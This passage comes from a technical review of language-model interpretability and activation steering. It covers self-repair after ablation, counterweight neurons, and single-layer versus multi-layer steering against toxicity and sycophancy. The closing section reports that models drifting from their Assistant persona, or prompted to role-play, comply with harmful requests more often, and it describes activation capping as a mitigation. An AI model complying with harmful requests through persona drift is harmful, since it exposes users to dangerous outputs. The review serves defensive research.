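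Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention part. They also moved from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

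Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Disabling it should lower the logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

The researchers tested several families of models, using a million tokens of text for some of them, and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers. On average it didn't restore the full effect, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so disabling a useful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation.

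Rushing and Nanda found that one cause of self-repair is the final normalization, which involves no response from later attention or feed-forward parts. Before computing the logits, the model normalizes the stream, in effect dividing it by its size. A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so disabling the head shrinks the stream, and the division then enlarges whatever is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. If disabling the head enlarges the remaining 9.5 by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69. It has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.19. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

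Individual neurons are another cause. Each feed-forward part contains thousands of them, and each writes to the stream along its own fixed direction. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, disabling the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons do this on different prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of tokens.

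A more speculative explanation of self-repair is the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each reduce the error in a running guess at the next token. Under this hypothesis, if one head fails to reduce the error, a later head that can do the same job does it instead. The evidence is mixed. Some heads do less when the residual stream already contains their output, as expected under the hypothesis, but the heads that continue repeated patterns in a text don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

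Layers may also correct one another when nobody has disabled anything. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), this happens several times on nearly every token of an ordinary run. Some of what looks like a response to damage could therefore be normal activity.

### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, the compensating parts already respond to a signal before anyone removes it, usually by opposing it, so removing the signal also removes that opposition. Deleting the signal can't test this because it measures the response at only one point, so the researchers varied the signal in steps.

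Their task asks a model whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the claimed fact. In each of four models, one or two neurons account for just over half of the effect on the verdict, and the researchers call these neurons the core. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives it a dose of

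$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron unchanged, $0$ removes the difference between true and false, and $-1$ sets it to its partner's value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the neuron to 3 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 1 is a dose of $-1$. Setting it to zero, a common way to ablate a neuron, is a dose of $-1.5$, which reverses the signal instead of removing it. If the activation on the false partner were 4 instead of 1, the same ablation would be a dose of $-9$. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the usual kinds of ablation all give uncontrolled doses. Such doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

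With the core at a chosen dose, the researchers took another unit, such as a later neuron or part of an attention head, and gave it the activation it has on the partner statement. The amount by which this lowers the model's preference for the correct answer is the unit's contribution, $E_r$. A positive value means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative value means that it opposes it. For doses between $-1$ and $+1$, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

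$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the contribution changes with the signal. The researchers call a unit with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral has values of about $-0.40$ for both $\mathrm{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ on true statements. On the line, its contribution is $-0.80$ with the core intact, $-0.40$ with the core's signal removed, and zero with the signal reversed. The measured contributions were $-0.77$ with the core intact and $+0.02$ with the signal reversed. With the signal removed, the neuron would still oppose the verdict, but half as strongly. Someone who tested only removal would see its contribution rise by 0.40 and might wrongly conclude that it had begun to help.

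The table gives the results for each model. The core's share is the fraction of the total effect on the verdict that disappears at a dose of $-1$.

| Model | Core neurons | Core's share | Units tested | Opposing slope | Reinforcing slope | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
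| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them opposing and 16 reinforcing. The researchers picked the units from the weights alone, looking for those that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of opposing to reinforcing may differ for other kinds of unit.

The last column shows how well the lines, fitted at doses of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$, predicted the responses at $+\frac12$ and $-\frac12$. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect prediction. The responses were smoother than the flat curve with a sudden rise that would appear if a backup switched on only after a large loss of signal. They weren't exactly straight, since interpolating between neighbouring doses predicted the new measurements better than the line did. The response levels off beyond a dose of $-1$, so the researchers claim the law only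 within the range they fitted.

They also found that a unit's slope tends to be steeper when the direction the core writes along is closer to the direction the unit reads. They calculated this closeness from the weights, without running the model. But it predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific evidence for the slope.

### One cause or several?

The idea that compensating parts already oppose the signal in the intact model is partly present in earlier work. Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure neurons and the late feed-forward parts in Chinchilla both lower a logit in the intact model and lower it less after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence that the opposition changes gradually with the signal. They also checked three of their strongest counterweights and found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights'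 contributions. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of about 30% because, as they point out, swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deleting a head does.

The data don't show that this is the *only* mechanism. The experiments cover one task and a single position in the text, and the paper leaves open whether the results carry over to other tasks, especially ones where the model writes longer text. It also suggests that counterweights may respond to signals spread over more components than the core. Depending on the model and the calculation, the compensating units in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral restored between 6% and 27% of what the edit had erased, much less than the 70% in Chinchilla. These figures measure different things, but they are consistent with other mechanisms playing a large part. On ordinary text, where a prompt has no natural partner,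 the dose also has no obvious definition. Nobody has shown that Rushing and Nanda's noise disappears once the dose is controlled, so their conclusion that self-repair has several causes still seems safer for language models in general.

The main alternative to the counterweight account is that dormant backups become active. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which John gives a drink to someone and the context shows that it must be Mary. Three attention heads normally help to write the right name. Disabling them lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the three main heads were disabled and the backups were held at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Disabling both groups together did 1.9 times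 as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of the three main heads on the same task. Of the ten heads in later layers, seven had responses that fit a straight line, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were known backups. Two other backups showed no measurable response.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because a head with a negative slope can still support the right answer. A head with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.3$ and $\gamma_r = -0.1$ contributes 0.2 while the main heads work and 0.3 when their signal is gone. Most people would call it a backup, but it counts as a counterweight under Ahmad and colleagues' definition. The extra damage from disabling both groups fits either account, since any unit with a negative slope matters more once the signal is gone. Testing whether a backup's contribution rises gradually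 or only after a threshold would distinguish the accounts, and so far the results from graded doses favour a gradual rise.

### What this means for removing a direction at every layer

None of these studies removed one direction at every layer and measured self-repair, so we can only infer what they imply about that method. They measured effects on the output and did not test whether the removed signal returned to the residual stream along the same direction. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers replace the missing features or only their effect on the logits. The Hydra effect is therefore weaker evidence for editing every layer than it first appears.

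A small example shows why the direction matters. Suppose the output is the sum of the stream's components along two perpendicular directions, $r$ and $q$. Layer 10 writes 1 along $r$. Layer 20 contains a counterweight that reads the component $s$ along $r$ and writes $0.2 - 0.7s$ along either $r$ or $q$. In the intact model $s = 1$, so the counterweight writes $-0.5$ and the output is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

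| Where $r$ is removed | Output if the counterweight writes along $r$ | Output if it writes along $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After layer 10 only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After layer 20 only | 0 | −0.5 |
| After every layer | 0 | 0.2 |

If the counterweight writes along $r$, removing $r$ at every layer also removes the 0.2 that would remain after a single early removal. If it writes along $q$, the extra removals have no further effect. In that case, a single late removal has a larger effect than removing $r$ everywhere, because the counterweight has already responded to the signal by then. Removing $r$ everywhere takes the signal away before the counterweight reads it, so the counterweight no longer writes its opposing output. Each real neuron writes along its own direction, so many cases probably fall between the two columns.

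Removing a direction at every layer wouldn't stop the repair that comes from normalization, because the stream still gets shorter when it loses its component along $r$, and the final normalization still enlarges the rest. If later layers do write the direction back, but only a few of them respond, as in the Chinchilla examples, removing it at a band of layers after the first edit might be enough.

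The nearest direct tests suggest that a more thorough edit can cause more compensation. As Gong and colleagues disabled more of the main heads, the backups responded more strongly. Ahmad and colleagues reversed two core neurons in different layers, separately and then together. In Gemma, where the neurons are in layers 28 and 33, the average contribution of 12 opposing units rose by 0.13 and 0.34 when each neuron was reversed alone, and by 0.43 when both were. In Mistral, reversing both had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

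Ahmad and colleagues also trained an edit that could add to the output of every attention and feed-forward part, at the last token of the prompt. In each model, between 3 and 10 units that had opposed the verdict or done nothing still began to support it. The edit reversed the verdict on both true and false statements only in Qwen. This edit comes closest to a layer-agnostic intervention, but it adds to activations instead of removing a direction. The training also favoured sparse edits, so the changes may have been concentrated in a few places.

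A direct test would remove the same direction first at one layer and then at every layer. Each time, researchers would compare a run where later parts of the network can respond to the removal with a run where those parts are held at their original outputs, except for any component along the removed direction. If the difference between the two runs is much smaller when the direction is removed at every layer, later layers were probably writing it back. If the difference stays the same, the compensation was probably reaching the output along other directions.

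## Does steering several layers work better than steering one?

Removing a component from the residual stream a second time has no further effect unless a layer has written it back in between. Additions, however, accumulate because the stream carries each one forward. If $v$ has length one and a researcher adds $2v$ at each of 8 layers, the stream ends up 16 units further along $v$, before counting anything the layers write in response. If adding $2v$ at only one layer has a weaker effect, the smaller total addition may be the only reason.

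One fair way to compare the two is to match the total dose, for example 16 units at one layer against 2 units at each of 8 layers. Another is to tune both versions to the same effect on the target behaviour and compare the harm they do. Matching the effect is often better, because the same dose isn't equally strong at every depth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the length of the residual stream vector varies so much with depth that a fixed addition can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

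The total dose overstates how far the stream moves when the vectors at different layers point in different directions. For example, eight perpendicular vectors of length 2 have a total dose of 16 but move the stream by only $2\sqrt{8} \approx 5.7$. Doses are also hard to compare across papers because the reported strength $\alpha$ multiplies a vector whose length depends on how the researchers made it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) therefore rescales vectors to a common length before comparing ways of extracting them. *TopoSteer* (2026) adds each chosen layer's own unscaled vector at the same strength, so its total dose rises with the number of layers.

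### A first-order model

For small doses, the effects of additions at different layers should roughly add up:

$$E \approx \sum_l s_l d_l$$

Here $d_l$ is the dose at layer $l$, and the sensitivity $s_l$ is the effect on the behaviour per unit of that dose, including everything later layers do with the addition.

Take a model with four layers whose sensitivities are 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and a budget of 4 units.

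| Doses | Total dose | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 at layer 2, the best layer | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1 at every layer | 4 | 1.0 |
| 4 at a layer picked at random | 4 | 1.0 on average, between 0 and 2.4 |
| 4 at every layer | 16 | 4.0 |

If effects are linear, spreading the budget evenly across the layers produces an effect equal to the budget times the average sensitivity. Steering one layer picked at random produces the same effect on average, but risks producing none. No division of the budget can beat spending it all on the most sensitive layer, because a weighted average of the sensitivities can't exceed the largest one.

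The 4.0 in the last row, from steering every layer at full strength, can't be compared directly with the best single layer's 2.4 because it took four times the dose. Steering only layer 2 with the same 16 units would give 9.6.

Gadgil and colleagues found that the best layer differs between inputs, and when it does, spreading can still change the success rate. Suppose that half of all prompts have sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.1 at two layers, and the other half have 0.1 and 0.6. Putting 4 units at one layer has an effect of 2.4 on half the prompts and 0.4 on the rest, while putting 2 units at each layer has an effect of 1.4 on all of them. The average is 1.4 either way. Spreading raises the success rate from 50% to 100% if the behaviour appears whenever the effect exceeds 1, but lowers it from 50% to zero if the behaviour needs an effect of 2.

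### When effects don't add up

The linear model can fail because of *saturation*, where each further unit at a layer has less effect than the one before. Suppose that in the four-layer model, a dose $d_l$ of up to 4 units at layer $l$ has an effect of $s_l(d_l - d_l^2/8)$. All 4 units at layer 2 now give 1.2, and an even spread over all layers gives 0.875. But 2 units each at layers 2 and 3 give 1.35, and the best division, about 2.7 units at layer 2 and 1.3 at layer 3, gives 1.4. Steering two good layers can therefore beat steering the best single layer, while spreading the dose evenly over every layer still does worse than either.

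This only works if each layer saturates separately. If the response flattens because a later layer that reads the accumulated component has saturated, it doesn't matter how many layers the component came from.

Compensation by later layers is a weaker reason to spread steering across layers than it seems. Ahmad and colleagues found that the compensating units they measured responded roughly in proportion to the signal, within the range they fitted. Proportional compensation reduces the effect of steering earlier layers but leaves the model linear, so steering the best single layer still works best. Spreading would help if compensation began only above some threshold, since several small interventions might each stay below it.

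A large addition also shrinks everything else that a layer reads, because the layer normalizes the stream first. If the stream has length 10 and a researcher adds 16 units at right angles to it, its length becomes about 18.9, and after normalization its original content is only 53% as large as before. An addition of 2 units leaves 98%, so if the researcher spreads the 16 units over 8 layers, the earlier layers still read a nearly normal stream. Spreading therefore disturbs the layers less than a single large addition at the first of the 8, which affects them all, but it may disturb them more than one at the last, which leaves the previous seven unchanged.

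### One layer against all layers

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared steering at one layer with steering at all layers, tuning the strength separately for each. They steered OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, to write answers that contradict a supplied document or make claims it doesn't support. They used these answers to train a detector, then tested it on real ones. The detector's score, the AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad answer above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance.

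The best detector scored 0.697 with steering at all layers and 0.692 with steering at one layer. Such a small gap between the best runs of two searches is no evidence that either approach works better.

The vectors all had length one. The best single-layer run added 9 units at layer 6, while the best all-layer run added 0.7 units at each of the model's 32 layers, for a total dose of 22.4. Together, the 32 vectors moved the stream by 22.4 units if they were parallel, but by only about 4 if they were perpendicular to each other. The study therefore didn't compare the two approaches at equal doses. It made the practical comparison, each approach at its best, but for only one concept and one model.

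The single-layer search covered only four layers, chosen by how strongly validation examples projected onto each layer's vector. The layers where a concept is easy to read may not be the ones where an edit works, so the search may have missed a better single layer.

The researchers also report that steering beat ordinary prompting in 12 of 24 single-layer runs and 12 of 28 all-layer runs. The all-layer figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where they test seven strengths for each method and count 19 successes in 28 runs on this concept across four methods.

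Steering at all layers clearly removes the need to search for a layer to steer, and Deshpande and colleagues give this as a reason for using it.

### Gains on one model and losses on another

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) got much less uniform results. They trained adapters (small additions to a model's weights) to make the model answer in elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. They calculated how each layer's activations change as an adapter is gradually switched on, and used the average change as a steering vector. They used a classifier to check whether the steered answers showed the intended style, alone or in combination with the others.

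The table gives the percentage of answers that did, first with steering at one layer and then at all layers. The last column shows how widely the all-layer vectors spread over the model.

| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Mean | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.2 → 66.0 | 74.2 → 89.8 | 77.8 → 87.8 | 64.7 → 81.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.5 → 0.3 | 60.1 → 56.9 | 35.4 → 45.6 | 32.0 → 34.3 | 20.3 |
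| Mistral-7B | 16.6 → 0.3 | 63.5 → 64.7 | 47.5 → 41.2 | 42.5 → 35.4 | 11.1 |

Qwen improved on all three styles by more than the measurement uncertainty. On Gemma, the 95% confidence intervals overlap for every style, so the small rise in the mean may be noise. Most of Mistral's loss comes from analogies, which almost disappeared. A simpler way of combining the adapters produced the same pattern. The mean rose from 55.4% to 76.4% on Qwen and from 31.8% to 33.7% on Gemma, but fell from 40.7% to 32.6% on Mistral.

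The Qwen result doesn't prove that several layers work together, because the experiment changed more than the number of layers. The all-layer vectors came from adapters trained at all layers, so they differed from the single-layer vectors, and the researchers don't report matching the total dose. They also chose the single layer by how well its activations separated examples with and without the style, not by how well steering worked there. If that choice was poor for Qwen, the first-order model would predict a gain from spreading the steering across layers, even without any interaction between them.

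The effective layer count is meant to describe how concentrated the steering is. Let $p_l$ be layer $l$'s share of the summed squared lengths of the vectors:

$$P = \frac{1}{\sum_l p_l^2}$$

The count $P$ is 10 when vectors of equal length are added at 10 layers and none elsewhere. It is about 1.9 for four layers with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Qwen had the lowest count and the largest gain, but Mistral, with the middle count, gained less than Gemma, which had the highest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. The count also wouldn't show which layers are important, because a long vector gets a large share even at a layer that isn't sensitive to it.

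Kunda and colleagues steered at one layer in their main comparison with other methods because the other methods tend to degrade a model's output when applied at too many layers at once. They say their own vectors avoid this, but the comparison in the table measures style, not text quality.

### CircuitSteer

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, argue that steering at several layers works if the vectors suit one another. Their method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of thousands, each with its own direction. It works in four steps:

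1. Link a feature at one layer to a feature at the next analysed layer if both are active on the same text and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10.
2. Keep the links that occur more often in examples of the target behaviour than in contrasting examples.
3. At each layer, average the directions of all features that belong to a remaining link.
4. Add these averages to the stream at their layers, all multiplied by the same strength.

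In Gemma-2-2B, the method steers layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. The minimum cosine of 0.10 is a loose requirement because it allows directions up to 84 degrees apart. It mainly excludes pairs of features that would cancel each other out.

To test whether more layers help, the researchers steered away from toxic text at one to four layers, with a strength of $-3$ at each. For comparison, they added difference-of-means vectors at the same layers. The first number in each cell is the drop in a classifier's toxicity score. The second is the perplexity of the steered text (a measure of how unpredictable it is) divided by the perplexity without steering, so 1 means no change.

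| Layers steered | Gemma, CircuitSteer | Gemma, difference of means | Llama, CircuitSteer | Llama, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 / 0.75 | 0.101 / 1.31 | 0.082 / 0.06 | 0.100 / 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.055 / 0.84 | 0.101 / 2.67 | 0.087 / 0.07 | 0.100 / 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.071 / 0.97 | 0.101 / 3.83 | 0.095 / 0.08 | 0.100 / 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.086 / 0.92 | 0.101 / 6.37 | 0.099 / 0.10 | 0.100 / 0.72 |

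Steering more layers with CircuitSteer's vectors removed more toxicity. Going from one layer to four slightly more than doubled the effect on Gemma and raised it by about a fifth on Llama. However, the strength per layer stayed the same, so the total strength grew with every added layer. Steering one layer at a strength of $-12$ would have shown whether the improvement came from the extra layers or the extra strength.

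The toxicity figures for the difference of means probably stayed constant because toxicity was already near its minimum. If steering one layer had brought it close to zero, steering more layers could hardly reduce it further, but the extra steering could still damage the text. These figures therefore can't show that extra layers are useless for this kind of vector.

On Llama, CircuitSteer's steered text had at most a tenth of the normal perplexity, so the paper's description of its perplexity as near baseline is true on Gemma but not on Llama. The researchers say a near-zero ratio of steered to normal perplexity indicates repetitive or collapsed text, yet they accept any ratio from 0.01 to 1.5 as fluent.

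Another control applied the difference of means at the same four layers of Gemma, at seven strengths from $-4$ to 2. On toxic prompts, its largest acceptable effect was 0.232, compared with 0.113 for CircuitSteer, but its text stayed within the perplexity limits at only two of the seven strengths, while CircuitSteer's did at all seven. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the difference of means passed only at a strength of zero, which means no steering. CircuitSteer reduced sycophancy by 0.057 and passed at four strengths.

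Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the alignment of the vectors, not the number of layers. But their control matches the layers and not the size of the intervention. If the feature directions have length one, as is usual for these autoencoders, their average can't be longer than one, and it gets shorter the more the directions differ. A difference of means can be many times longer. It may already be too strong at a strength of $-1$, and they tested nothing between $-1$ and zero.

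Tests that removed parts of CircuitSteer give mixed support for the claim about alignment. On Gemma, dropping the alignment requirement pushed the text outside the perplexity limits on sycophancy but slightly improved the toxicity result, from 0.075 to 0.088. Steering only a single middle layer also failed Gemma's sycophancy test. On Llama, however, the single-layer version reduced sycophancy more than the full five-layer version at the same strength per layer (0.193 versus 0.128) and disturbed the text less (a perplexity ratio of 1.04 versus 1.49).

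### A rough match of doses

The strongest hint that steering several layers works better comes from another test in the same paper, on the larger model Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers added difference-of-means vectors at one layer or at several and measured how much toxicity fell.

| Strength per layer | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.122 | 0.241 |
| −2 | 0.162 | 0.301 |
| −3 | 0.197 | 0.383 |
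| −4 | 0.209 | 0.417 |

Quadrupling the steering strength at one layer increased the effect by only 71%. Such saturation could make it more effective to spread the steering over several layers. Steering several layers at a strength of $-1$ each did have a larger effect than steering one layer at $-4$. The multi-layer versions on the smaller models used two or three layers. If the larger model's version used three, with vectors of similar length, it achieved its larger effect with three quarters of the total strength.

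This is the only comparison here that comes close to matching dose, and it does so by accident. The vectors may have had different lengths, the single layer may not have been the best one, and the paper gives no perplexity for either version. Still, if the single layer was well chosen, the linear model alone wouldn't predict this result.

The same paper's main experiment compares the methods, each at its best strength within the perplexity limits. On the five combinations of model and task where both versions of the difference of means had an acceptable setting, steering several layers did better than steering one on four. On Gemma, for example, steering several layers reduced toxicity by 0.070, while steering one reduced it by 0.022. But the search stopped at a strength of $-4$, and none of the single-layer results were near the upper perplexity limit, so steering one layer more strongly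 might have worked better.

CircuitSteer's effects on general ability were small. At a strength of $-3$, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 46% to 43% on Gemma and from 67.2% to 64.1% on Llama. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it fell from 23.6% to 22.0% on Gemma and from 82.4% to 80.0% on Llama. Intervening at several layers therefore need not ruin a model, but without single-layer results on the same tests, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the extra layers.

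### Fitting each layer to the edits before it

Steering at many layers often damages text, perhaps partly because of how researchers usually make the vectors. A difference of means at layer 8 includes what layer 8 and all the earlier layers added. Suppose that each of the first 8 layers adds one more unit along a sentiment direction in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones. The difference of means is then 1 unit after layer 1, 2 after layer 2, and 8 after layer 8. Adding 8 units at layer 8 reproduces the natural difference. Adding the difference of means for each layer at that layer gives a total of $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ units, more than four times the natural difference.

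*Steer Like the LLM* draws this distinction for prompts. The accumulated effect of an instruction at layer $l$ is everything it has changed up to that point, while its local effect is what layer $l$ itself contributes. Steering at one layer should imitate the accumulated effect, and steering at every layer should imitate each layer's local effect, which is one unit in the sentiment example. According to the paper, a poor imitation at one layer also adds noise that travels through the rest of the network. Its method therefore trains the edits at all layers together, for example by penalizing the distance between steered and prompted activations at every layer. This discourages edits that bring their own layer closer to the target but push later layers away from it.

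Activation transport deals with the same problem by fitting the layers in order. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a separate map for each number in an activation:

$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta$$

To reduce toxicity, for instance, they record the values of this number on toxic and on harmless texts, sort both lists, and choose $\omega$ and $\beta$ so that the map brings the toxic values as close as possible to the harmless ones. If the toxic texts give 1, 2 and 3 and the harmless ones 10, 14 and 18, the map is $T(a) = 4a + 6$. Adding the difference of the means, 12, would give 13, 14 and 15, which have the right mean but are too close together.

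A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far to move each value:

$$a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

The values reach the target at $\lambda = 1$ and go no further, whereas increasing the strength of ordinary steering always pushes the activation further, even into regions that did not occur in training.

The researchers fit the first layer's map, run the model with that map in place, fit the second layer's map on the resulting activations, and continue to the end, much as concept scrubbing does with its erasers. They report that this works better than fitting all the maps at once, possibly because maps fitted separately can correct for the same difference repeatedly. If the two kinds of text differ by $d$ at the first layer and later layers merely pass the difference on, each separately fitted map would add another $d$, whereas with maps fitted in order, the first would close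 the gap and the rest would add nothing.

However, this holds only if the target activations stay unchanged. In the paper's formal definition, texts from both groups pass through the earlier maps. If those maps only shift activations by a constant, both groups move together and the gap between them stays the same, so fitting the maps in order wouldn't by itself prevent steering too strongly.

With $\lambda = 1$, the method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% on Llama3-8B. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 and 0.8 points, respectively. Plain shifts, fitted in the same order but without the scaling factor $\omega$, did about as well, reducing the toxic shares to 0.54% and 1.38%. Scaling therefore seems to matter little, at least for toxicity.

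On one version of TruthfulQA, maps at all the normalization steps raised accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama. The strongest competing method reached 24.5% and 30.1%, but it differs in much more than the number of layers, so these results don't isolate the benefit of steering more layers. The total dose is also hard to define, because some of the maps don't change the residual stream directly. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes them as acting after the normalization steps in Gemma and after certain feed-forward matrices in Llama.

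Fitting the maps in order is limited because each map is fixed before the later ones are learned. *LinEAS* (2025), a successor to activation transport, argues that fitting in order only partly resolves the inconsistencies between layers. It instead learns all the maps together, so that the activations at every chosen layer resemble the target activations when all the edits are active.

### Varying the strength with depth

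Even with well-fitted vectors, there is no reason to give each layer the same dose. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the dose as a fraction of the activation's length:

$$x' = x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert \hat{v}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a stream of length 20 gets an addition of length 2, and a stream of length 100 gets an addition of length 10. This scaling is meant to make steering strengths comparable between layers and models. Using it at every layer of a model whose stream grows with depth would also put most of the steering in the late layers.

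Whether that helps depends on where the sensitive layers are. In the four-layer model from earlier, suppose the stream has lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Dividing the 4 units in proportion to these lengths gives doses of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 and an effect of 0.88. This is slightly worse than an even spread because the largest dose goes to the fourth layer, where it has no effect. Dividing the units in proportion to the sensitivities gives doses of 0.4, 2.4, 1.2 and 0 and an effect of 1.84. That is less than the 2.4 from steering the best layer alone, but if the sensitivities are uncertain, the result doesn't depend entirely on the estimate for one layer.

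*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) rotates each activation to a target cosine similarity with the steering direction, without changing the activation's length. The target is $\alpha$ times the absolute value of the activation's original cosine similarity with that direction, calculated separately for each layer and token. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation with a cosine of 0.4 gets a target of 0.2, while one with a cosine of 0.02 gets 0.01. This is meant to avoid the large rotations that a single target everywhere would force on activations unrelated to the concept.

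This spares unrelated tokens, but using it to guide steering across layers assumes that steering has an effect at the layers where the concept is visible. That assumption failed in the model that Okamoto and Sarti studied. A schedule based on measured effects would avoid this mistake, but measuring them requires steering each layer separately, and steering every layer at once was supposed to make that search unnecessary.

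## Does choosing the layers well beat spreading over all of them?

Steering every layer avoids the search for layers that respond, but skipping that search makes sense only if it would have gained little. Several studies from 2026 did search, and their targets differed widely: a band of 8 or 16 layers, whichever layers pass a geometric test, three attention heads in one layer, or layers chosen separately for each input.

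### A floor under a band of layers

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a chat model's usual helpful character, the Assistant, from other characters it can play. They had models answer questions in 275 roles, such as an editor or a jester. At each layer, they computed this direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average activation over the roles from the average when the model behaved normally. In some conversations, such as those with a user in emotional distress, the activations drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis, and models were then more likely to give harmful answers.

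To prevent this drift, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum for the activation's component along the axis. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ as the minimum:

$$x' = x - v\,\min(v\cdot x - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $x = (1, 2, 3)$, the component of $x$ along $v$ is $v\cdot x = 2.2$. With $\tau = 2$, the component is already above the threshold, so the minimum in the formula is zero and $x$ doesn't change. With $\tau = 3$, the component is 0.8 too low, so the formula adds $0.8v$. This gives $(1.48, 2.64, 3)$, whose component along $v$ is exactly 3.

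Suppose the next layer adds $(-0.5, -0.5, 1)$, which lowers the component to 2.3. A second cap with the same axis and minimum would add back the missing 0.7. If the layer had raised the component instead, the second cap would have done nothing. Each later cap therefore corrects only what the layers in between have taken away, plus any difference between the axes and minimums at different layers. This means capping several layers doesn't build up a large change the way repeated addition does.

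Lu and colleagues report that they had to cap several layers at once to see useful effects. Yet adding a vector along the axis at a single middle layer made harmful answers much rarer. This may be because an addition can push the activation past its typical value, so some of the effect remains even if later layers partly reverse it, while a cap only restores a typical value.

They set the minimum from 912,000 recorded responses, some from the normal Assistant and some from the model in other roles. The 25th percentile of the components gave the best compromise between safety and ability. It was also close to the average for the normal Assistant. They then varied the depth and width of the band:

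| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 |
| Widths tested | 4, 8, 16 | 8, 16, 24 |
| Best width | 8 | 16 |
| Best band | 46 to 53 | 56 to 71 |

With these bands, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The reduction is relative, so a model that had complied with 80% of the prompts would still comply with about a third. Overall performance didn't drop on tests of instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), mathematics (GSM8K) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench), and some settings improved it slightly. The researchers seem to have picked the bands using the same tests, so the results may be a little worse on new prompts. They also added up the changes on the four tests when they compared settings, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another.

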